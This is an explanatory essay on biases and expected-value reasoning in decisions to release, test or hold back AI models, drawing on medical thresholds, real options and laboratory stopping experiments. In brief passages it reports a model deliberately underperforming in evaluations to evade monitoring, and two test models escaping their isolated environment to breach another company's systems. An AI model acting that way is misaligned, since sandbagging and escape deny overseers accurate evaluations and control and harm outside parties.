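# Biases in decisions to release or hold back an AI model

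## What a release decision weighs and how to calculate it

After training an AI model, a company faces a release decision, which is the choice to release the model, hold it, release it to a limited group, or test it further. Developers make this choice under pressure from competitors and with incomplete evidence, since tests cover only a small part of what a model will do once millions of people use it. They can err by putting a harmful system into wide use or by keeping a useful one from people who would have benefited.

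Psychologists and economists have studied choices of this kind for decades, mostly among students, managers, doctors and investors, and have found several ways in which people make choices that their own evidence doesn't support. Anticipated regret is the pain people expect to feel if they learn that another choice would have turned out better, and it can lead them to choose the option they expect to regret least. Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement, or rating one's own work more highly, than the evidence allows. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. People who let sunk costs influence them may show escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing.

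Calling any of these a bias requires a standard to compare it with, and the usual one is expected value. An option's expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Rational decision making in medicine*, a review written for doctors, describes the rational choice by this standard as the option with the highest expected value.

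### The options and the evidence

Developers rarely hold back a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its tasks and for telling users what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up whenever a task becomes difficult. Astra was better than its predecessors at persisting with difficult tasks.

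Limited release is an option between full release and holding a model back. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from the public because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, then released a version several months later. By the autumn of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all restricting their most capable hacking configurations to vetted users.

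Testing further differs from holding a model back because the developer expects to decide again soon, with more information. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) bases a proposal for regulators on two such decisions. The first is whether to release the model immediately or try it in a closed setting, and the second is whether to release or withdraw it, given the results of the trial. A company may have several such steps. OpenAI requires one safety review before its own employees can use a model that has been in research and another before outsiders can, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

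OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the evidence that the company collects before it updates ChatGPT. Automated evaluations put the model through fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talk to it to look for faults that don't show up in the automated scores. Safety evaluations test its answers to malicious users and to people in distress. For the most capable models, they also cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and include "red teaming", in which testers attack the model on purpose. A small number of users also get the new version in an A/B test, and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. These sources can conflict, as they did before the GPT-4o launch of April 2025, when the scores looked good but some of the expert testers were uneasy.

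*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decision depends on an evaluation before they start building it. This matches the mathematics, where a test that cannot change the decision has no value, however well it is designed.

### Two errors and a threshold

Here, a flawed model is one whose release would do more harm than good, whether or not tests show this. A developer can err by releasing a flawed model or by holding back a sound one. Stricter standards make the first error rarer and the second more common, unless they also bring in new information.

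Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer published the standard solution in 1975. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, the method is to write down the expected value of treating and of not treating, and to find the probability of disease at which the two are equal. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, presents this threshold as a balance between the consequences of leaving a sick patient untreated and those of treating someone who did not need it. The same algebra applies to releasing an AI model, but a developer has few comparable launches from which to estimate the relevant probability, whereas a doctor can often use records of many similar patients.

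Suppose, in arbitrary units, that releasing a sound model gains 10, that releasing a flawed one loses 60, and that holding gives 0 in either case. The developer puts the chance of a flaw at 10%. Release is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3,

which is better than holding. The release threshold is the highest probability of a flaw at which releasing still has a better expected result than holding. Writing p for that probability, the two options are equal when (1 − p) × 10 = p × 60, so the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%. More generally it is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. At 10% the model is under the threshold, though not by much.

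### What a test is worth

The developer could also buy a test before deciding. It costs 1, catches 80% of flaws, and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have a flaw. The test would raise an alarm for 80 of those and for 90 of the 900 sound ones. It would pass the other 20 flawed models and 810 sound ones.

| Test result | How often | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Value of releasing | Better choice |
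|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 83% | 20/830, or 2.4% | 8.3 | Release |
| Alarm | 17% | 80/170, or 47% | −22.9 | Hold |

An alarm from a fairly good test leaves the chance of a flaw slightly below one half because sound models are nine times as common as flawed ones. Even a low rate of false alarms therefore produces more false alarms than true ones.

A developer who tests a model and follows the result gains 8.3 in 83% of cases and 0 in the rest. That averages 6.9, or 5.9 after subtracting the cost of the test, compared with 3 for releasing untested. The test's value, 3.9, is how much it improves the expected result of the decision before its cost is subtracted. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information. A perfect test would be worth 6, because the developer could release every sound model and no flawed one. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives the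 rule that a source of data is worth obtaining only if its expected value is greater than its cost.

The same work defines a separate value for additional data once a first result is in, and this value can be very different from that of the first data. After a first test finds no flaw, a second, independent test of equal quality will usually confirm what the developer already believes. In about 12% of cases it raises an alarm, which increases the chance of a flaw to 16.5%, just past the threshold. The developer then holds back a model whose release would have lost about 1.5 on average. Avoiding that loss in 12% of cases is worth about 0.18, less than the test's cost of 1.

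After an alarm, a second test is worth nothing because the developer will hold the model whatever the result. Even a clear result would only lower the chance of a flaw from 47% to the same 16.5%, since the order of the two results doesn't matter, and 16.5% is still too high for release. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to influence what the doctor does.

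A stopping rule says when to stop gathering evidence and act. If p is the chance of a flaw, testing first is worth 8 − 21p and releasing at once is worth 10 − 70p. When only one test is available, the developer should therefore release without testing if p is below about 4%, hold if it is above about 38%, and test if it is in between. The model starts at 10%, within the testing range, and either test result would move p outside that range.

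However, the rule covers only the next test, so it can mislead. Suppose that after the alarm the developer plans up to two more tests and will release only if both come back clear. Two clear results would lower the chance of a flaw to about 4%. The plan is worth about 3.2 and costs 1.6 on average, because the developer skips the second test if the first raises another alarm. A test that has no value alone can therefore be worth running as the first of two.

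That conclusion depends heavily on the tests being independent. If the first test missed a flaw because nobody thought to look for it, a similar test will probably miss it too, so a second clear result adds almost nothing. Rerunning an evaluation until it passes is worse, since the developer is then counting luck as evidence. Running a large number of similar tests doesn't help much either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is useful evidence, but because the tasks all came from one company's internal work, it is much weaker than 54,000 independent tests would be. OpenAI also found that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.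 A model that did this unprompted could pass many related tests for that reason alone.

### Bias, values and incentives

The threshold depends on the payoffs as much as on the evidence, so two careful people can disagree about the same test results without either being biased. Someone who counts the harm from a flawed model as 120 has a threshold of 10/130, about 8%, and would hold the model at a 10% chance of a flaw. A colleague who counts the harm as 60 would release it. The tuberculous meningitis article likewise notes that the treatment threshold varies with the subjective weight that clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits.

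A bias is a departure from the decision that a person's own payoffs and evidence support. For example, a manager shows a bias by accepting the figures of 10 and 60, seeing an alarm, agreeing that the chance of a flaw is now 47%, and releasing the model anyway because the training run was expensive. The calculation leaves out the cost of the training run because it is the same whether the manager releases the model or holds it back.

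A commercial incentive can lead a company to release a model too early even if its reasoning contains no errors. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) shows in an economic model that firms can adopt a risky technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage to society. Suppose the developer would bear only 20 of the 60 in damage. It would then gain from release whenever the chance of a flaw is below 10/30, or 33%. At a 25% chance, release is worth 2.5 to the company and −7.5 to society as a whole, including the company. Teaching managers about psychology would not change this incentive. Taxes or liability might, though Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax on harm does not by itself produce the best outcome in a model where developers' beliefs about the risk differ and the regulator cannot observe them.

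Seen from outside, a bias, a lenient view of the harm and a commercial incentive can all look like the same early launch.

### When nobody can take the model back

The base example leaves out the fact that holding a model is easier to reverse than releasing it. A developer that holds a model today can release it next month, but may be unable to recall a model it has already released. Holding therefore keeps a choice open. Economists treat such a choice as an asset and call it a real option, after the financial contract that gives its owner the right to buy something without the obligation to do so.

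*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) is the classic statement of why the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" is wrong for investments that a firm cannot reverse. Investing now gives up the chance to invest later with better information. In the paper's simulations, under reasonable assumptions, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. The base example has the same structure. Releasing at once has a positive value of 3, but it is still a mistake because it gives up a plan worth 5.9.

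The option's value depends on how far the developer can undo a bad release. Suppose it could withdraw a flawed model quickly enough to cut the loss from 60 to 15. The threshold rises to 40%, immediate release is worth 7.5, and the test's value falls from 3.9 to 0.3, which is less than the test costs. Quick withdrawal can therefore substitute for much of testing, provided that the harm is slow and someone notices it.

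Uncertainty about the size of the harm also favours waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), an investor's model of companies that buy AI systems, derives the general result that when the possible outcomes spread further apart around the same average, waiting and small trials gain value while the value of immediate deployment does not change. If the loss from a flawed model in the release example were equally likely to be 20 or 100, instead of a certain 60, releasing now would still be worth 3. A developer who could first learn which figure was true would release in the mild case, worth 7, and hold in the severe one, worth 0, for an average of 3.5. The analogy is limited because Tewari's companies learn by waiting, since other firms keep improving the technology, whereas a developer that postpones a launch without running tests may learn very little.

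In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numerical parameters set during training) anyone could download, modify and run on their own machines. It had already delayed the launch once, and this time it gave no new date. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," wrote Sam Altman, the chief executive, in a statement that Silicon UK reported. Aidan Clark, who led the team, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The delay meant that OpenAI went longer without responding to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had started a wave of open competition in January.

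The launch came on 5 August, a little over three weeks later (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the usual safety tests were not enough because attackers could retrain the published model for harmful purposes, and OpenAI could not add safeguards or cut off their access. Its testers therefore asked whether such retraining could raise the model to the danger level OpenAI calls "High" in biology or cyber security, and whether publication would add much to the biological capabilities of existing open models. They concluded that the answer to both was no. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe these tests, in which OpenAI's own researchers played a skilled and well-funded attacker, and write that the results contributed to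 the decision to release.

In the example's terms, the retraining experiment helps estimate the chance of a flaw, and the comparison with other models helps estimate the size of the loss. If an attacker can already get nearly the same help elsewhere, release adds only the extra help the new model gives. Wallace and colleagues gave this extra help more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publication. They did not put the competing open models through the same hostile retraining, so they probably underestimated how much those models could help an attacker and overstated what OpenAI's model added. Relying on this comparison as a general policy is also risky, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in danger. It is unclear how much of this testing took place during the delay,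 or whether the extra weeks changed anyone's mind. Still, the calculation favours waiting when the possible loss is large, the model cannot be recalled and testing takes only a few weeks.

A company can withdraw a model more easily if it runs the model on its own computers, but withdrawal does not repair damage already done. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable" among its criteria for choosing which dangers to track most closely.

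A serious argument against waiting is that it helps only if it brings information, and some harms may come to light only when people use the model. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however widely it has adopted the technology, and they find that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that only use reveals harm and that wider use reveals it sooner, so early adoption becomes a way to test for harm.

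The base example fits Gans's framework with little change. There are now two periods of equal weight, each bringing a gain of 10 if the model is sound or a loss of 60 if it is flawed, and a full release in the first period reveals any flaw before the second. If the developer can then withdraw the model, release is worthwhile up to a 25% chance of a flaw, compared with 14% in the simple case. If the developer cannot withdraw it, releasing to everyone at once is best only below about 8%. At 10%, the best first step is a partial release, which limits the damage and still gives the developer some evidence about whether the model is flawed.

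Both models describe a planner choosing for a whole society, so they are only a rough guide to one company's launch. The two models differ on whether tests can find the flaw before release, which probably varies by flaw. Testers can check for known dangerous skills in a laboratory, but OpenAI wrote in 2025 that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone. The case for learning by release is therefore strongest when the harms are mild and slow and the company can withdraw the model.

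### What the example leaves out

Developers have to estimate numbers like the 10, 60 and 10% used here, but they can check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. With a 10% chance of a flaw, release is better than holding until the loss passes 90, so a developer who is sure only that the loss lies between 30 and 80 can still rule out holding, though not testing. Extreme losses are harder to handle. If a flawed model could lose 10,000, release is better than holding only when the chance of a flaw is below about 0.1%, and reaching that level would take four clear results in a row from the test described above. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the four tests are independent, which is the assumption developers are least able to check.

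The single figure for loss also doesn't show how the loss is divided among the company, its customers, and people who never chose to use the model and have no say in the decision. The gain is divided among the same groups, so holding back a sound model can also hurt outsiders, such as patients a better medical assistant would have helped.

Competitors affect both the benefit and the harm of a release. If a competitor launches first, releasing a sound model may gain less than 10. In the example, testing first remains better than immediate release unless the delay would remove more than about 3.6 of the 10. A competitor's launch can also reduce the extra harm from one's own, as in OpenAI's comparison with existing open models. A developer seldom knows how careful its competitors are being. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),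 OpenAI said that a pause in training its most capable models had hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Finally, holding a model is not always safe, although the example sets its value at 0. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, CBS News reported. By August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Suppose that using a flawed model inside the company has a value of −15. The release threshold then rises from 14% to 18%, but only because holding has become worse, which is not a good reason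 to launch sooner. "Hold" covers two choices, shelving the model or continuing to use it in-house, and the second needs its own evidence. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before employees may use its most capable models, and a bad result blocks that use.

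## When people stop testing and decide: the experiments

Few people work out the value of another test before deciding whether to run it. Economists and psychologists use sequential choice experiments to study what people do instead. At each step, participants choose whether to act now or wait for more information or a better offer. The researchers set the odds and payoffs, so they can calculate the best stopping rule and measure how far participants depart from it.

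### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time and each costs money. His method keeps a running total of the evidence, which rises when an observation favours one hypothesis and falls when it favours the other. The decision maker continues until the total crosses one of two boundaries, which are set further apart when the stakes are high and closer together when observations are expensive. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

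In *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2021), students guessed which of two urns a computer had picked at random. One urn held six white balls and four black ones, and the other held four white and six black. Before guessing, students could pay to see balls drawn from the chosen urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. A white ball multiplies the odds of the mostly white urn by 1.5, and a black ball divides them by 1.5. A black ball therefore cancels a white one, and only the lead of one colour over the other matters. A lead of two gives a 69% chance of guessing right and a lead of five gives 88%, however many balls the student has seen.

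A right guess earns A$20 and a wrong one earns nothing. If each ball costs A$0.50, the best rule is to stop at a lead of two. After the first ball, a second is worth buying only because a third and fourth may follow. The second ball cannot improve the guess by itself, because it either confirms the first or cancels it, and a player left with even odds may as well keep the original guess. Similarly, in the release example, a test with no value alone could be worth running as the first of two.

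In that example, the boundaries are about a 4% and a 38% chance of a flaw when one test is available. Allowing further tests raises the upper boundary above 47%. Unlike the boundaries in the urn task, these are not centred on 50%, because the two errors are not equally bad.

### Too few cheap tests, too many expensive ones

In the experiment, described in a 2019 working paper by Descamps and colleagues, 162 students at an Australian university played 80 rounds each. They paid A$0.10, A$0.50 or A$1 per ball, and the price stayed the same throughout. A new ball appeared every two seconds until the player stopped and guessed. The screen showed the contents of both urns and every ball so far, and players learned after each round whether they had been right. The computer picked one round at random to determine their pay.

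| Price per ball | Lead at which to stop | Average balls under the best rule | Average balls students drew | Expected payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$0.10 | 5 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 13% |
| A$0.50 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11% |
| A$1 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 | 24% |

Students who paid A$0.10 drew half as many balls as they should have and stopped at an average lead of just under three. A lead of three gives a 77% chance of being right, compared with the 88% they could have had. Those who paid A$0.50 drew nearly three balls too many, yet their average lead at stopping was 2.3, only slightly above the two that the best rule requires. Only 6.8% of all decisions matched the best rule exactly, and 23.5% came within one ball of it.

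Descamps and colleagues also varied how they described the payoffs. Some players read that a right guess would earn them A$20, and others that they already had A$20 and would keep it only if they guessed right. The two groups did not differ significantly at any price, though one might expect the second group to draw more balls, because many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

Practice helped only when balls were expensive. At A$1 a ball, players ended the session about one ball away from the best rule. At A$0.50, they moved towards it but still drew too many balls. At A$0.10, they were no better after 80 rounds, probably because it is hard to notice from one round to the next that you are guessing right 77% of the time instead of 88%.

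### Bias or random error

In the working paper, Descamps and colleagues tested several explanations. Dislike of risk did not fit the players' choices, partly because risk-neutral players did no better than the others. Short-sightedness did not fit either, because a player who always treated the next ball as the last would have bought only one ball at every price. Regret at having missed a good moment to stop could explain why players drew too many balls, but its estimated strength was nine times as great at a price of A$1 as at A$0.10. This suggests that the regret term was only capturing what the rest of the model failed to explain.

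Confirmation bias, the habit of giving extra weight to evidence for what one already believes, fit the players' choices best. At all three prices, players behaved as if a ball that agreed with their current view counted for 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as it should. Early in a round, a player with this bias expects too much from the next ball and so overpays for expensive ones. After a few balls in the same direction, the player is already too sure and stops buying cheap ones.

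The published version by Descamps and colleagues has a simpler explanation. Players compare the value of stopping with the value of drawing again, and each comparison includes a random error, which economists call a Fechner error. These errors favor neither choice, but they can produce the whole pattern because a player who stops by mistake can't resume, while one who continues by mistake can still stop later. At A$1 a ball, the best rule ends after one ball, so the only possible mistake at that point is to draw too many. At A$0.10, it takes 19 balls on average, which gives the player about 18 chances to stop too early. With a 5% chance of a mistake each time, a player would avoid stopping early only about 40% of the time. Mistakes are also easy to make at that price, because even with a lead of four, another ball is worth only about A$0.06 more than it costs.

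This affects whether the pattern counts as a bias. A player who slips departs from the decision that the payoffs and evidence support, but nothing pushes that player towards haste or caution. Stopping early or late on average therefore doesn't prove that players are impatient or timid. Advice to "test more" would help players at A$0.10 and hurt them at A$1, whereas setting a stopping rule before the first ball could help at both prices. Confirmation bias remains a possible explanation because it fits the same averages.

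An outsider who knows only that someone stopped quickly can conclude even less. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024), a theoretical paper on Wald's problem, notes that long thought may not be worthwhile when a problem is extremely hard. If the urns held 51% and 49% white balls, seeing the first ball would raise the chance of a right guess by one percentage point. That increase is worth A$0.20, so a player who must pay A$0.50 to see the ball should guess at once. A developer may also be right to abandon an evaluation from which it would learn almost nothing, but that doesn't justify releasing the model.

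### Learning when to invest

Waiting brings information in the urn task, but in *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) it brings a better price. The experiment used the kind of irreversible investment that McDonald and Siegel had analysed. On a screen, 69 students watched the value of an investment move up or down five times a second. The value started equal to the cost and tended to rise. Each student could buy once per round, earning the difference between value and cost, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment.

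The best rule is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain margin, which is larger when the value swings more widely and when the opportunity is less likely to vanish. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), students invested at an average margin of 18% where the best margin was 18%. In two differently designed groups where the best margin was about 50%, they invested at 32% and 34% on average, and where it was 80%, they invested at 61%. So they invested too early when they should have waited longer. Releasing a model as soon as its expected value is positive is a more extreme form of the same mistake.

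The students improved over 80 rounds. In the last 20, the two middle groups reached 37% and 40%, and the third group averaged 80%, exactly the best margin. But the standard deviation of individual margins in the third group rose from 21 to 82 percentage points, so many of its students were still far from the best rule.

Students changed how long they waited after seeing profits they had missed. The value stayed on the screen after they bought, so those who bought too early could see it keep rising, and they tended to wait longer in the next round. Those who missed a profitable opportunity tended to wait less. A developer usually gets feedback this clear on only one of its two possible errors. If it releases a flawed model, users may expose the flaw, but if it holds back a sound one, nobody finds out that the model would have done well.

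### Searching among several options

A developer may also have to decide how many versions of a model to examine, and how closely, before choosing one. Bouhlel, Chessa and colleagues (2019), in *When to stop?*, built a game with this structure. Players had 100 clicks and ten options with hidden values between 1 and 100. They used some clicks to look at options and then chose one, which earned them a tenth of its value for each remaining click. In one version of the game, looking at an option took ten clicks and revealed its exact value. In the other, a single click gave a rough estimate and further clicks refined it.

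When looking was expensive, players examined 2.46 options on average, slightly more than the best number, 2.35. When it was cheap, they examined too few options and checked each one too closely. They examined 3.95 options when the best number was 5.37, and clicked about three times on each when once was best. With practice their payoffs rose from 81% to 92% of those under the best strategy, but the number of options they examined fell further below the best number, so the higher payoffs don't show that they had learned how much to search.

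Bouhlel and colleagues recruited 77 people and analysed data from 66. They excluded nine who often chose an option other than the best they had found and two who failed a comprehension test, so the results come from the more careful players.

In all three experiments, people changed their behaviour in the right direction, but too little. A tenfold rise in the price of a ball should have cut the average number of draws from 19.1 to 1, but the average fell only from 9.4 to 4.2. The investors' margins should have ranged from 18% to 80%, but ranged only from 18% to 61%. Players should have examined more than twice as many options when looking became cheap, but they examined only about 60% more.

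Whether people stop too early or too late depends heavily on the task. Van de Wouw, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining human sampling rates across different decision domains*, note that people commonly stop too early when the options are numbers, such as prices. But when Furl and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose a potential partner from photographs of faces, participants looked at too many. If switching from numbers to faces can reverse the error, nobody can safely predict whether people will stop safety evaluations too early or too late.

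### When nobody knows the odds

The students in the urn task knew exactly what each urn contained. Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988) compared models of such decisions and pointed out that they generally assume the decision maker has this kind of information. AI developers do not have it. According to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), it is impossible to fully anticipate before deployment how an AI model will interact with a complex environment. A developer may therefore be unable to put a single figure on the chance of a flaw.

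Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, studied Wald's problem for a decision maker who has only a range of plausible probabilities and guards against the worst of them. Their example is the head of a biotech company who is looking for conclusive proof that a new drug works. The longer the proof fails to appear, the less promising the drug looks. An executive with a single estimate gives up once the chance of success has fallen far enough. An executive who guards against the worst case worries at first that the drug is useless and the search is a waste of money. But when it comes time to give up, the worst case is that the drug works and the proof just hasn't turned up yet, so this executive keeps searching long after the other would have stopped.

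An executive who foresees being unable to stop testing later may stop early, often well before someone with a single probability estimate would. In the model, when the executive stops is partly random, because mixing stopping and continuing protects against both fears. A wider range of plausible probabilities strengthens the tendencies to test too long and to stop too soon, so the same dislike of unknown odds can lead to either endless testing or a snap decision.

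The same overlong testing can occur in the release example. Suppose the developer can say only that the chance of a flaw is between 5% and 30%. A test that finds no flaw lowers this range to between about 1% and 9%. A developer who had started from a single estimate of 10% would now be at 2.4% and would release the model. A developer who guards against the top of the range would still be at about 9% and would find another test worthwhile.

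Hasty stopping also requires that holding back a sound model count as a loss in itself, for instance because patients go without a better medical assistant. In the example, holding is worth 0 whether or not the model has a flaw, so the worst case is always the highest chance of a flaw, and the developer acts on that figure. If holding back a sound model is a loss, the worst case can change. The developer may worry at first that the model is sound and that months of testing will be wasted, and later that it is flawed and the tests have missed it. A developer who foresees the second worry may release early so that it can't affect the decision.

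Auster and colleagues offer a theory that they did not test on people. It is debatable whether the behaviour they describe is a bias, because calculating expected value requires a probability, and someone who cannot justify one has some reason to decide based on the worst case instead.

### From students to AI developers

No published experiment appears to put AI developers through a release decision. The nearest evidence about AI and waiting comes from companies affected by the technology. Tewari cites Fridgen and colleagues (2026), who found that firms whose staff were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the public launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. Fridgen and colleagues interpret this as a decision to wait until the uncertainty cleared. But nobody knows how long those firms should have waited, so we can't tell from this finding whether they waited too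 long.

The weak response to changed conditions is the laboratory result most likely to carry over to AI developers, because it appeared in three different tasks. Under Wald's rule, the amount of testing depends on the cost of a test relative to the stakes, so raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the cost. If developers also adjust too little to the stakes, they will test minor updates too much and potentially dangerous models too little. The experiments cannot establish this hypothesis, but it is worth checking against real testing schedules.

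The stakes were tiny, as a student in the urn task played for A$20 in only one round out of 80. Multiplying the prize and the price of a ball by a million would not change the best rule for anyone maximising expected value, but people might take more care, or fear one error more than the other. The students also bore the whole cost of their mistakes, so the experiments cannot show how far commercial incentives lead a developer to test too little.

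The evidence in the laboratory was also unusually simple. Each ball was independent of the last, carried the same information and cost the same. Safety tests overlap, and the losses from another week of testing can jump when a competitor announces a launch. Developers therefore have to judge how informative a test is and how much a delay would hurt, which the laboratory tasks did not require. They could get either judgement badly wrong even if they then chose the best point to stop based on it.

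The students also had far better conditions for learning than AI developers do. They saw the result of each choice within seconds and then faced the same problem again, up to 80 times. Even so, those with cheap balls did not improve. A company makes only a few major releases a year, each of a different model, and some harms take months to appear. Developers are therefore likely to learn less from experience than the students did, although they know much more about their subject.

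Finally, every student decided alone. A release decision usually passes through testers, managers and executives, who may see different evidence and want different things. If their errors were independent, averaging their judgements would remove some of the random error that may explain the urn results, but it would do little about an error they all shared, such as trusting the same faulty evaluation.

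## How fear of regret and blame shifts the decision

In the investment experiment by Oprea and colleagues, students adjusted their timing after seeing profits they had missed. People can also avoid a choice because they expect to regret it. A developer can dread a mistake that nobody else will ever notice, whereas blame comes from other people and depends on what they find out and whom they hold responsible. A company can influence blame by changing its rules, but it has much less control over how much regret its staff feel.

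### Regret theory

David Bell and, working separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in 1982. In their account, people care about what they got and also about what they would have got from the option they turned down. In a choice between two options, the felt value of a result is

x + R(x − y),

where x is the value of the result itself and y is the value that the other option would have brought in the same circumstances. The function R turns the difference into a feeling. It is negative when x is below y, which is regret, and positive when x is above y, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing.

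In the release example, a sound model gains 10, a flawed one loses 60, holding gives 0, and the release threshold is 14%. Suppose that the developer's regret equals half of any shortfall, and leave out rejoicing to keep the sums short. Releasing a flawed model now feels like −90, because holding would have avoided the loss of 60. Holding a sound model feels like −5, because release would have gained 10. The two options feel equal when

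(1 − p) × 10 − p × 90 = (1 − p) × (−5),

which gives p = 15/105, still 14%. Regret cancels out whenever it is proportional to the shortfall and equally strong for both errors, so a developer who dreads mistakes may still make unbiased decisions.

Regret moves the threshold only if it weighs more heavily on one error than the other. Loomes and Sugden assumed that people regret large shortfalls out of proportion to their size. If the developer's regret equaled the full shortfall of 60 but only half the shortfall of 10, the threshold would fall to 11%. People may also feel worse about harm they caused than about a benefit they failed to provide, or they may expect to learn about only one of the errors.

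### Too many tests after good news, or after bad

Suppose the developer weighs the harm from releasing a flawed model three times as heavily, as a loss of 180, and feels no regret about holding. The chance of a flaw above which it holds the model then falls to 10/190, or about 5%. If no test is available, this developer holds a model with a 10% chance of a flaw, even though releasing it has an expected value of 3 by the developer's own figures.

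After one clear test the chance of a flaw is 2.4%, low enough for release even with the lower threshold. In the base example a second test is worth 0.18, less than its cost of 1. To the fearful developer it feels worth about 2.5, because if the second test raised an alarm, the chance of a flaw would be 16.5%, and releasing the model then would feel like an average loss of 21. The developer therefore runs a test that isn't worth its cost. If that test is also clear, a third has no value by itself, because even an alarm would leave the chance of a flaw at about 4%, still low enough for release.

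Regret can also push towards release. Suppose a competitor has just had a great success with a similar model, and the developer would feel a loss of 20 if it held back a sound one. The threshold rises to 30/90, or 33%. After an alarm the chance of a flaw is 47%, so the developer still holds the model back, but it now wants another test. A clear result would lower the chance to 16.5%, which is too high for release in the base example but low enough here. The test therefore feels worth about 8.6 to the developer, but the releases it leads to lose about 1.5 each on average.

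| What the developer feels | Release threshold | Felt value of a second test after a clear result | Felt value of a second test after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | 14% | 0.18 | 0 |
| A released flaw counts three times | 5% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Holding a sound model counts as −20 | 33% | 0 | 8.6 |

Extra testing does not always reflect caution, because a developer that retests only after bad results may be looking for a way to justify the launch.

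### Waiting for a missed peak

In *Too Proud to Stop*, Viefers and Strack (2014) gave 44 students in Berlin a fictitious stock to sell in each of 65 rounds. The price started at 40. Twice a second it either rose by 6%, with 52% probability, or fell by about the same proportion. Each step also had a 0.7% chance of ending the round and leaving an unsold stock worthless. The students knew these odds, and earned the price minus 40 if they sold in time. To maximise expected value, they should have sold the first time the price reached 128.

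In 1,279 of the 2,860 cases, the student sold before the round ended. Someone with a fixed cut-off sells the first time the price reaches it, which is always a new peak. Only 25% of sales were at a new peak. Another 16% matched an earlier peak, at a price the student had already passed up, and 58% were below an earlier peak. The students also didn't keep to one price across rounds, as each student's highest and lowest selling prices differed by at least 50 points.

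To explain this, Viefers and Strack used a version of regret theory in which sellers compare the sale with the highest price so far. The value of a strategy is the expected value of the sale minus a fraction of the expected value of selling at that peak. Waiting at a new peak is risky because the price may climb further and then drop, leaving the seller with more to regret, so regret makes people plan to sell early. At the average strength of regret Viefers and Strack estimated, 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, a risk-neutral seller would plan to sell at a little over 100 instead of 128.

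A seller who misses that moment and sees the price fall will wait for it to return to its old peak. Further falls can't raise the peak, so they add nothing to the regret. Selling now would make the shortfall final, but if the price climbs back, the seller can avoid regret altogether. Sellers who never missed the moment would never be in this position, and their choices would look exactly like those of someone who feels no regret but has a lower cut-off.

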